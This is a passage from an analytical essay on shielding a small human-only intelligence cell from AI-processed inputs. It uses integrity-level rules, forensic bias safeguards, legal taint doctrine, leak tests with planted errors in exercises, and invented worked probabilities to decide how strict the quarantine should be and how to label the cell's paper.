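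The cell should therefore spend some of its time reading a random sample. If four linguists work from the strong list and two read at random, they will find about 32 relevant messages a day from the list and about three a week from the sample. Like the earlier check on set-aside messages, the sample can show that the list is missing something, but it will seldom turn up a small group such as the hospital calls. Adding hospital phone numbers to the list is easy, but somebody still has to think of hospitals first.

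A linguist who handles forty messages in an eight-hour day also has only 12 minutes for each. That is long enough to listen to a short call and note its subject, but the linguists could translate only a few in full. Keeping six linguists on duty seven days a week takes at least nine people, not counting cover for illness or night shifts.

### A rule against reading down

Computer security has a formal rule for this kind of separation. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the American non-profit MITRE, developed a model for protecting data from corruption. Ordinary secrecy rules stop people from reading material above their clearance. Biba's strict integrity rule works in the opposite direction: a subject (an active part of the system, such as a running program) may not read material of lower integrity than its own. If i(s) is the integrity level of subject s, and i(o) that of the material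 o, then

s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).

Under a companion rule, s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s). Because no reader ranks above what it read, and nothing written ranks above its writer, information can never rise above the level where it started, however many readers and writers it passes through.

The gatekeeper can assign each item a level equal to the strictest grade at which the cell could still read it. The transport office's AI-drafted paper gets level 1, and the machine transcript of the quartermaster's call gets level 2. The recording of that call gets level 3, because a model picked it out. A recording that a linguist chose gets level 4 if a model proposed the line and level 5 if a person did. A cell at grade 3 may read anything at level 3 or above. A document that combines several items takes the lowest level among them, so even a linguist's careful note gets level 1 if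 it quotes the press summary.

The guarantee depends entirely on the labels. Suppose a machine translation arrives without one, and the gatekeeper mistakes it for a linguist's work and gives it level 3. The cell reads it and cites it in a paper that also gets level 3. Everyone who relies on that paper then takes the machine translation for a linguist's, and they have no reason under the rule to check. One such item makes the guarantee false, and one is likely over a long crisis. If the cell receives 60 items a day and the gatekeeper wrongly admits one in a thousand, the chance of at least one mistake in 30 days is 83%. Unlabelled items should therefore get level 1 until somebody has traced them.

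Biba also described a more permissive rule, the low-water mark. A subject may read anything, but its level falls to that of the lowest material it has read and never rises again. Biba considered this awkward for computers, since a program could lock itself out of its own work and would have to restart to recover. The rule describes people fairly well, because an analyst who has read the transport office's paper can't undo having read it.

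The cell can use both rules. The gatekeeper applies the strict one to deliveries. If something gets through anyway, the gatekeeper lowers the level of the analysts who read it, for the question it concerns. If only one analyst has read the paper and hasn't discussed it, the other four can still write a grade 3 judgement.

### Admitting an item anyway

The strict rule will sometimes exclude the only warning. For example, a partner service might send a machine-translated report that fuel convoys have left for the border, but refuse to share the original. Under the rule, a grade 3 cell would never see the report.

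The analysts can't ask for a report they don't know about, so the gatekeeper has to propose the exception. A reviewer from outside both the cell and the main staff should decide. The reviewer first checks whether the cell could get the same information in an acceptable form, perhaps from a satellite picture of the road. If not, and the report might change the cell's judgement, the reviewer can admit it.

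The five analysts then record their judgement before they open the report, and their paper gives the judgement with and without the report. The report keeps its low level, and so does any conclusion that depends on it. An exception should cover one item, not a whole feed, because a standing exception for the partner's reports would move the cell to a lower grade unnoticed. The reviewer should also count the exceptions, because a cell that receives five a day is no longer working at grade 3, regardless of its written rules.

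### Evidence before context

Forensic laboratories have more experience of controlling what experts see. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* explains that official investigators found circular reasoning had played a part in the error, meaning that the suspect's print influenced what examiners saw in the print from the crime scene. The paper says the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response.

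Linear sequential unmasking is designed to prevent this. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence and writes down the findings, with a statement of confidence, before seeing the suspect's sample. The procedure also limits how far the examiner may change those findings afterwards. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an expanded version for other kinds of expert, who begin with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them.

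Experts seem to need some protection from biasing information. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements when they believed that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

The benefit of controlling the order of the evidence is less clear. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) asked 252 people, many of them medical examiners or forensic pathologists, to judge four deaths, each from a single gunshot. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. Half the groups also received a background story and scene photographs that suggested suicide, and the others received versions that suggested homicide. Participants given the suicide story gave 153 final answers of suicide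 and 25 of homicide. Those given the homicide story gave 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide.

Participants who judged the autopsy first changed 45.4% of their decisions after reading the story, while those who read the story first changed only 16.3% after seeing the autopsy. Recording the autopsy judgement first exposed the story's influence but didn't prevent it, and may have made it stronger. In the suicide version, 95% of the final answers that chose between suicide and homicide were suicide when the story came last, compared with 75% when it came first. The homicide version shows no such difference. Many participants left questions blank, and relying on the story was partly reasonable because a photograph of a wound often can't show who fired the gun.

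This is another reason for the cell to keep its first judgements unaltered. It also suggests that never delivering the transport office's paper gives more protection than delivering it late.

But hiding the context doesn't always make a measurable difference. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) gave fingerprint examiners and students full case information, an edited version or none. They found no effect on how either group compared fingerprints or shoe prints. Context probably matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, and a mobilisation that could be an exercise or an attack is very ambiguous. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students estimated the probability of a military attack from a series of reports. A confirming report from an expert raised their estimates when it came first.

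Experts also disagree about which version of the evidence is least biasing. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's police interview. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement, while 16 would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Supporters of the recording called it the original and most accurate evidence. Others feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them. A linguist who hears fear in the quartermaster's voice might likewise read too much into an ordinary call. This gives the cell a reason to have a second linguist work from a human transcript, but only a weak reason to go back to the machine transcript.

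The analogy with forensic work has limits. A fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know about a confession to compare two prints, so a laboratory can safely withhold it. The five analysts can't judge whether a call about ammunition fits an exercise unless they know what the railways and hospitals are doing, and any of that context may have come through a model. Sequential unmasking also starts with a print that somebody has already collected, so it doesn't protect against a triage model that leaves evidence out.

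### Who has to prove it

American criminal law requires prosecutors to show that their evidence is clean when a defendant has been compelled to testify. The government can compel people to testify about their own crimes if it promises not to use that testimony, or anything derived from it, to prosecute them. It may still prosecute them with other evidence, but under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors must prove that this evidence comes from a legitimate source "wholly independent of the compelled testimony". Defendants only have to show that they testified under such a promise.

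Anyone who wants the cell to read an item should have to show where it came from. The gatekeeper should be able to exclude an item without proving that a model handled it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Steps to Avoid Taint*, an archived page of advice to prosecutors, explains how to prepare for this. Before the witness testifies, prosecutors write a signed and dated summary of the evidence they already have, with its dates and sources. They keep the testimony in a secure place, log who has access to it, and record the date and source of everything they learn afterwards. The cell can do the same by sealing a dated list of its evidence with its first judgement, locking away the excluded papers and logging who opens them.

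Even careful precautions can fail. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress compelled two of them, Oliver North and John Poindexter, to testify in public. The independent counsel preparing to prosecute them recorded witnesses' statements before the hearings and shielded his staff from the testimony. *United States v. Poindexter* (Gesell, 1988), the trial judge's opinion, shows that almost eight weeks before a third defendant testified, the grand jurors were told to avoid all news about him.

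Juries convicted both men, but a federal appeals court set the convictions aside because witnesses had been exposed to the compelled testimony. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law* reports that in North's case the court demanded an examination of each witness's evidence, if necessary "line-by-line and item-by-item". The independent counsel considered this so burdensome that he dropped the case. Chief Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented, pointed out that North's lawyers hadn't identified a single instance of tainted testimony.

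The prosecutors had protected themselves but couldn't protect the people who supplied their evidence. A cell could easily make the same mistake. If the linguist who translates for the five analysts spends the morning correcting machine translations of the same calls for the main staff, the machine's version may well influence what the linguist hears that afternoon. The quarantine therefore has to include linguists, imagery analysts and anyone else who prepares material for the cell.

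Asking these people whether anything influenced them is not enough. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Allen* (2017), two former bankers appealed against their convictions for manipulating Libor, an interest rate that banks used to price loans. A key witness, their former colleague Paul Robson, had read and annotated testimony that British regulators had compelled them to give. The court ruled that a general denial of influence can't satisfy the prosecution's burden when a witness's account has changed materially after reading such testimony. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the most persuasive evidence was that Robson's statement from before he read the testimony omitted or contradicted important parts of what he later said. The analysts' sealed judgements would allow a similar comparison.

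Analysts who give a general denial may be sincere. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* reports a survey of 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries, most of whom agreed that bias is a problem in their field. Few believed it affected them personally, and many thought willpower alone could prevent it.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented in *Kastigar* because he thought the burden of proof would not protect witnesses. He argued that only the prosecutors could trace where their information came from, and that even an honest prosecutor couldn't be certain that none of hundreds of employees had used the testimony. The cell's gatekeeper is in the same position. A defendant at least has a lawyer who looks for taint, but the cell has nobody in that role unless the organisation appoints someone, perhaps from its audit office, to challenge the gatekeeper's decisions.

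The legal standard is too strict for a cell in other respects. A court can let a guilty person go free to protect a constitutional right, but a prime minister can't ignore a true warning just because its lineage is incomplete. Prosecutors can also often show what they knew before testimony was compelled, because the testimony is a known document with a date. The cell may have no such baseline, since models have been processing intelligence for years and much of what the analysts know about the neighbour's army may already have passed through one.

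### Leaks

A quarantine can also fail through contacts that nobody thinks of as inputs. The most obvious is the main staff's ten-minute morning briefing, which the cell should end or have the gatekeeper replace with a written notice about practical matters. Corridor talk is harder to stop. A colleague who says "still looks like an exercise to us" in the canteen queue has passed on the main staff's conclusion. Separate rooms help, as does a shared understanding that nobody discusses the neighbour with the five analysts.

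News reports can do the same damage. In a case against members of a security team called Raven 23, the government's main grand jury witnesses admitted they had read news reports that may have tainted parts of their testimony (D.C. Circuit, 2011). The government presented an edited case to a second grand jury, which returned an indictment, but the defendants challenged it as tainted. Analysts have to keep reading about the country they study, but they can record what they read and when.

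Many search engines now place an AI-written answer above the results, and an analyst looking only for a link will probably read it. The administrator can block these answers or provide a search tool without them, although a model may still rank the links. Linguists have a less obvious problem with online dictionaries, where a model may have written the definitions or example sentences. A printed dictionary avoids this but lacks recent slang, so the linguists should keep their own glossary.

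The quarantine has to prevent analysts from seeing autocomplete suggestions as well as from using them. In the co-writing experiments described earlier, people's opinions shifted even when they accepted none of the suggested words.

Shared databases are probably the hardest source of AI-processed text to block. The file on the quartermaster may contain a paragraph that somebody pasted from an AI summary two years ago without noting the source. The cell could work from its own copy of the database, with untraced entries removed, but would then have to pay someone to maintain it. The cell can also contribute to circular reporting if the main staff's drafting tool uses the cell's latest paper and the cell's view comes back a week later in another office's assessment.

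### Planting an error

An organisation can test for leaks by placing a distinctive error in the AI-processed feed and seeing whether it appears in the cell's drafts. Suppose every recording in an exercise refers to a Major Halek, and exercise staff change the name to "Halvik" in the AI-drafted assessments. If "Halvik" then appears in the cell's paper, some part of those assessments has reached the cell.

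The error has to be in a detail the analysts would have reason to repeat, such as an officer's name or a unit number, and it has to be one they would be unlikely to make themselves. It also has to suit the cell's grade. A grade 2 cell is allowed to read machine transcripts, so finding an error from a transcript in its drafts would not show a leak. Staff can put a different misspelling in each possible route, such as the briefing slides, the shared database and the transport office's paper, to learn which one leaked. They should also search notes and early drafts, because an editor may correct the name before the final version.

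The closest precedent comes from forensic science. *Insights*, from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center puts test samples into its examiners' normal casework so that they don't know they are being tested. A study of the programme covered 51 firearms cases submitted between 2015 and 2021.

Intelligence services shouldn't adopt the practice of planting errors in normal casework. A false name in the live feed would reach the main staff as well as the cell, and could reach the prime minister during a real crisis. Staff should plant errors only in exercises, on separate copies of the systems, and remove every copy afterwards. The fabricated reports about Iraq's mobile weapons plants show how long a false claim can stay in circulation when nobody withdraws it.

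A clean result does not rule out leaks. If staff plant 20 separate errors and none of them appears, the true leak rate could still be as high as 14%. An analyst may also have read the transport office's paper and absorbed its conclusion without mentioning the major.

To test for that kind of influence, exercise staff could plant an unusual explanation in the AI-drafted papers, such as that the neighbour is mobilising to put down a mutiny, and then check whether the analysts list it among the possible explanations. Since analysts might think of a mutiny unprompted, staff would need a comparison group doing the same exercise without those papers in the building.

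## Deciding how strict the quarantine should be and what the cell may claim

A stricter quarantine tends to leave the cell with less evidence, so the cell will probably be wrong more often. It can still be more useful to the prime minister than an accurate cell that repeats the main staff's mistakes, provided its analysis doesn't become too weak and the shared inputs were wrong often enough to justify excluding them.

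### What a weaker but separate cell adds

In the earlier worked example, the two channels shared an input, each was wrong 19% of the time, and 13% of their agreements were mistaken. Suppose a quarantine removes the shared input. With less to read, the cell is wrong 25% of the time, but its errors are independent of the main staff's, who still err on 19% of questions. Both are wrong on 4.75% of questions (19% × 25%) and both are right on 60.75% (81% × 75%), so about 7% of their agreements are mistaken. All the figures in this example are invented.

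| Invented case | Cell on shared inputs | Quarantined cell |
|---|---|---|
| Cell is wrong | 19% | 25% |
| Agreements that are mistaken | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Questions on which the two disagree | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Disagreements in which the cell is right | 50% | 41% |
| Cell's accuracy when the staff are right | 90% | 75% |
| Cell's accuracy when the staff are wrong | 43% | 75% |

The last two rows explain the improvement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) splits people's accuracy in a similar way, according to whether an AI got the same item right. Assistance can raise accuracy on items the AI gets right and lower it on items it gets wrong, which leaves overall accuracy unchanged but makes the person less useful as a check. The cell on shared inputs has this problem, since it does best on the questions where the prime minister didn't need it.

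When a quarantined cell that is right three times in four agrees with the staff, the odds that their verdict is correct triple. Agreement from the old cell, which worked from shared inputs, multiplied those odds by only 1.6. The quarantined cell's error rate could therefore rise from 25% to about 39% before its agreement became less informative than the old cell's.

The drawback of the quarantine is more disagreement, and the quarantined cell is wrong in 59% of the disagreements. Its dissent is still informative. For someone who began at even odds, the staff's verdict of "exercise" leaves a 19% chance of attack, and the cell's dissent raises that to 41%. Over 100 questions, the quarantine produces about 18 more disagreements to investigate and exposes about six more staff errors. Three investigations per error are worthwhile if the error would have been missing a surprise attack, but probably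 not for a routine weekly question. A prime minister who has seen the cell proved wrong in most disagreements may also stop listening to it.

### What would break the calculation

The calculation assumes that the two channels make independent errors, which is probably not quite true. A linguist listening to the quartermaster on a crackling line may miss the same "not" as the machine, both may misread a code word, and a deception by the neighbour's army would target everyone who listens. The quarantined cell loses its whole advantage if joint errors exceed the chance rate by about 5 percentage points, an error correlation of 0.30. At 0.22, the correlation Byun and Wilder found between people's and a model's predictions of experimental results, 11.6% of agreements would be mistaken. The comparison is rough because their figure measures the size of errors instead of counting right and wrong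 answers, but it suggests that small overlaps matter.

A low correlation isn't enough either. In one of Byun and Wilder's comparisons it was only 0.175, yet a cautious method of combining the model's forecasts with the human ones reduced the squared error by less than 1% compared with recalibrated human forecasts alone. The gain was small because the model's squared error was more than twice the people's. In an intelligence service, the quarantined cell could easily be the weaker source.

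The example also assumes that the cell errs equally often in both directions, but a cell that sees little evidence may say "exercise" by default. If it misses 40% of attacks but raises a false alarm over only 10% of exercises, its average error rate at even odds is still 25%. When the cell and the staff both say "exercise", the chance of an attack is then 9.4%, so the cell's reassurance is worth less than if its errors were balanced. Its warnings are worth more, because when the cell warns of an attack and the staff don't, an attack is now more likely than not (58%).

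Finally, the gain depends on how often the shared inputs were wrong. If the error rate was below about 2.8%, the old cell would already be close enough to independent that weakening it would increase the share of agreements that are mistaken. A service should therefore measure its input errors before it pays for a quarantine. The measurement may not show whether a quarantine would help, since the plausible range in the earlier retranslation example (1% to 6%) includes rates above and below 2.8%.

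### Why the cell can't count on being more accurate

Forecasting contests no longer give supporters of a human-only cell much reason to hope that experienced people will judge better than machines. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

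Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to a team didn't improve it, and a team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind the professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records, although the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the benchmark's questions are about things like share prices and temperatures, whereas Good Judgment takes its topics from decision-makers. The objection is fair, and people may well be better at judging an army's intentions, but nobody has shown that they are. The quarantined cell would also have less evidence than the staff.

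The cell is therefore worth having only if it makes different errors. Equal accuracy doesn't show whether it does, because two equally accurate forecasters may fail on the same questions or on entirely different ones.

### Four answers to how strict to be

Even the strictest of the five grades can't guarantee analysis free of AI influence, since newspapers and analysts' own habits may still carry it. A purist would say that only a strict quarantine makes the label "human-only" honest, because hurried leaders will take the label literally and, once a rule allows some AI-processed material, people under pressure will find reasons to allow more. This is a strong argument against using the label loosely.

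The word "AI" is also too broad for this purpose. The definition in ODNI's *ICD 505*, the American directive on AI, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. A search tool that ranks its results would probably count. An organisation can more easily be honest by describing what the cell read.

At the other extreme, the cell could keep the shared inputs and rely on unaided judgement. This takes little effort and leaves the cell with all the evidence. It also makes disagreements easier to interpret, since they can come only from reasoning or background knowledge, and it would have suited the circumstances of the Israeli failure in 1973. But the cell would still be right on only 43% of the questions the staff get wrong, and most of its errors on those questions would come from inputs it could not check.

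This answer also needs a clear line between preparing evidence and judging it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* also calls for agencies to rethink the usual sequence of stages. If they abandon that sequence, there may be no point at which a cell receives finished inputs and begins its own analysis.

Others would object that withholding good AI-processed evidence leaves the cell too weak to help. According to Harvard's Belfer Center (2024), American law requires the intelligence director's office to appoint someone to ensure that finished intelligence is "based on all sources of available intelligence". A quarantined paper doesn't meet that standard, so an American service would need legal advice on how to issue one, and should at least tell readers what the cell didn't see.

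The volume of material also makes the cell's job harder. According to a May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was taking in 70,000 new data points a second by 2023. Five people can't usefully sample that without machines. The same article argues that AI can now test rival hypotheses at scale, which is part of what a dissenting cell is for, and warns that decision-makers may bypass agencies that fail to modernise.

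The case for adopting AI quickly across a whole service is even stronger. In *Software-Defined Intelligence* (2026), Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns that without change the American agencies risk becoming obsolete before they realise it. CIA director Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" and would take smart risks and correct its course as it went. *Emergent Intelligence* argues that teams of people and AI respond more effectively, especially when a situation changes fast, as a mobilisation does.

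These are good reasons for the main staff to use AI, but they don't show that a small second channel should use the same AI, because the service gets the benefits of adoption even if five people abstain. Correcting course also requires somebody to notice that the course is wrong, and a channel that makes different errors is one way to catch this. Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow", but people can decide badly if they work from a bad transcript.

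Rapid adoption makes a quarantine harder to maintain. According to Ratcliffe, the CIA made nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months, or about 15 a week. Any of them might change how a feed works, and if one did, the cell's lineage record would be out of date until somebody noticed.

The worry about the cell's weakness becomes decisive if the cell errs more than about 39% of the time. A cell that chooses its own messages from a poor watch list, and so finds five relevant ones a day instead of 19, might well err that often. Only exercises with known answers could show whether it does.

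The remaining option, usually the best, is to quarantine only the inputs on which the judgement depends. The cell keeps most of its evidence and uses its linguists' time where a mistake would matter. In the worked example, suppose these checks catch half of the bad inputs, and the cell answers correctly whenever it catches one. The cell is then wrong on only 14% of questions. When the two channels agree, they are wrong 7.5% of the time, almost the same as under the full quarantine. When they disagree, the cell is right 62% of the time.

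Nobody has measured whether checking a few items would catch half of the bad inputs. The checks could fail badly if the important evidence never reached the cell, or if the analysts chose the wrong items to check. So the procedure for choosing items has to begin before the analysts read anything.

### Finding the decisive items

1. **Write the questions first.** Before reading the day's material, each analyst lists the facts that would distinguish an exercise from preparation for an attack. Somebody can then ask about hospitals even if no message mentions one.
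2. **Reverse the answers.** For each question, the analysts estimate the chance of attack if the answer is reassuring and if it is alarming. They keep the three to five questions whose reversal would change their judgement, or would take the estimate past the point at which the government would act.
3. **Find the items.** The gatekeeper looks for the material that answers each question and holds back the machine's versions. If several answers came through the same model, the analysts should also estimate what would follow if all of them were wrong, since one fault could have affected them together.
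4. **Apply the strictest grade the cell can afford.** The question with the largest effect comes first.
5. **Record what didn't get its check.** This goes into the paper.

In the invented case, the cell normally works at grade 2, so it reads machine translations but no AI-drafted assessments or summaries. The analysts estimate a 25% chance of attack if every answer is reassuring, and the government would put its forces on alert at 40%. The answers to four questions could raise the estimate to 40%.

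| Question | Processed answer, held by the gatekeeper | Chance of attack if the truth is the opposite | Check the cell can afford | Linguists' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are hospitals preparing for casualties? | No transcript mentions it | 55% | Grade 4: people search for hospital lines and listen to 60 calls | 4 hours |
| Are the brigades keeping their live ammunition? | No, they will hand it back on the twelfth | 50% | Grade 3: two linguists listen to the recording separately | 1 hour |
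| Is the railway line to the border closed for military traffic? | No, for repairs, in a partner's machine-translated report | 45% | None, because the partner won't share the original | – |
| Are the reservists staying in uniform? | No, they will be home by the twelfth, in a machine-translated article | 40% | Grade 3: an analyst reads the original and traces the claim | 40 minutes |

The checks take 5 hours and 40 minutes, just within the six hours a day that the cell's two linguists can spare. The imagery analyst doesn't need to check the machine's count of 34 tanks at a railhead. An exercise and an attack both need tanks, so even a badly wrong count would move the estimate by only a point or two.

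The hospital question gets the most time because the only answer from the processed material is that nothing relevant turned up, so people have to search the unsorted store to check it. If the service has already deleted the low-scoring calls, the paper should say that nobody could check this answer.

For the railway, the reviewer lets the partner's report in as an exception, and the cell asks for a satellite picture of the line. Until the picture arrives, the analysts give two estimates, one that uses the report and one that doesn't.

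The linguists hear the "not" on the quartermaster's recording. The original article contains the governor's "if all goes well". Five of the hospital calls are about clearing beds or stocking blood. The cell raises its estimate to 65%, or 70% without the railway report, while the main staff still call it an "exercise".

A fully quarantined cell would be wrong in most disagreements with the main staff. But the prime minister can judge this one on its evidence, because the cell's dissent rests on particular recordings that the main staff's own linguists can listen to that afternoon. If they also hear the "not", the staff will have to explain why the brigades need live ammunition after an exercise. A cell that only had a different impression of the same transcripts couldn't offer such a test.

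Edmondson argues that analysts strengthen their professional discipline by making their choice of posture explicit. Writing down the grade for each decisive question has a similar benefit, because anyone who later relaxes a check has to change the record.

### What to put on the cover

The cell could send its paper with this description:

> AI-free assessment. An independent team has concluded that the neighbour is preparing to attack.

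Like the earlier "human-only" label, this describes the analysts but not what they read. A more accurate version would be:

> Five analysts wrote this paper without AI tools, AI-drafted assessments or AI summaries (grade 2). They put the chance of an attack at 65%. The judgement depends mainly on four questions. On ammunition and reservists, people worked from an original recording and article that a model had selected (grade 3). On hospitals, people also chose which calls to hear (grade 4). The exception is the railway closure, where the cell relied on a partner's machine translation and could not obtain the original. Without that report, the estimate would be 70%. The paper cites 40 items. For 6 of them (15%), the cell could not establish who or what had processed them. Models selected most of the others, and the main staff had access to the same material.

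The misleading version would do more harm if the cell had agreed with the staff. With the original shared inputs, their agreement justifies 87% confidence in "exercise" for someone who began at even odds, but a prime minister who believes the label will be 95% confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this mistake correlation neglect, and here the cell's own cover would have caused it.

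The untraced share can mislead because it counts every item equally, regardless of importance. Six untraced weather reports would hardly matter, but a single untraced message about ammunition might invalidate the whole judgement. The cell should therefore name in its statement any untraced item that bears on one of the four questions. If it has exercise results, it should also report how often it was wrong and how often both channels were wrong together, so that readers can judge how much weight to give the paper.

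American citation rules already require part of this for single items, and the May 2026 article in The Cipher Brief proposes extending analytic standards to AI inputs, prompts and the choice of model. The cell's statement applies the same idea to a whole paper and also covers what the cell shares with the main staff.

The accurate statement is too long for a leader to study in a crisis, so the cover can carry its first paragraph and the exception, with the rest on the next page. It also helps if the leader already knows the grades. When the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency introduced its label for machine-made products, its director stressed that the president, the defence secretary and military commanders needed to understand it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*.

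Someone outside the cell should approve the wording, preferably the auditor who challenges the gatekeeper's decisions, because the cell's members have an interest in sounding more independent than they are.
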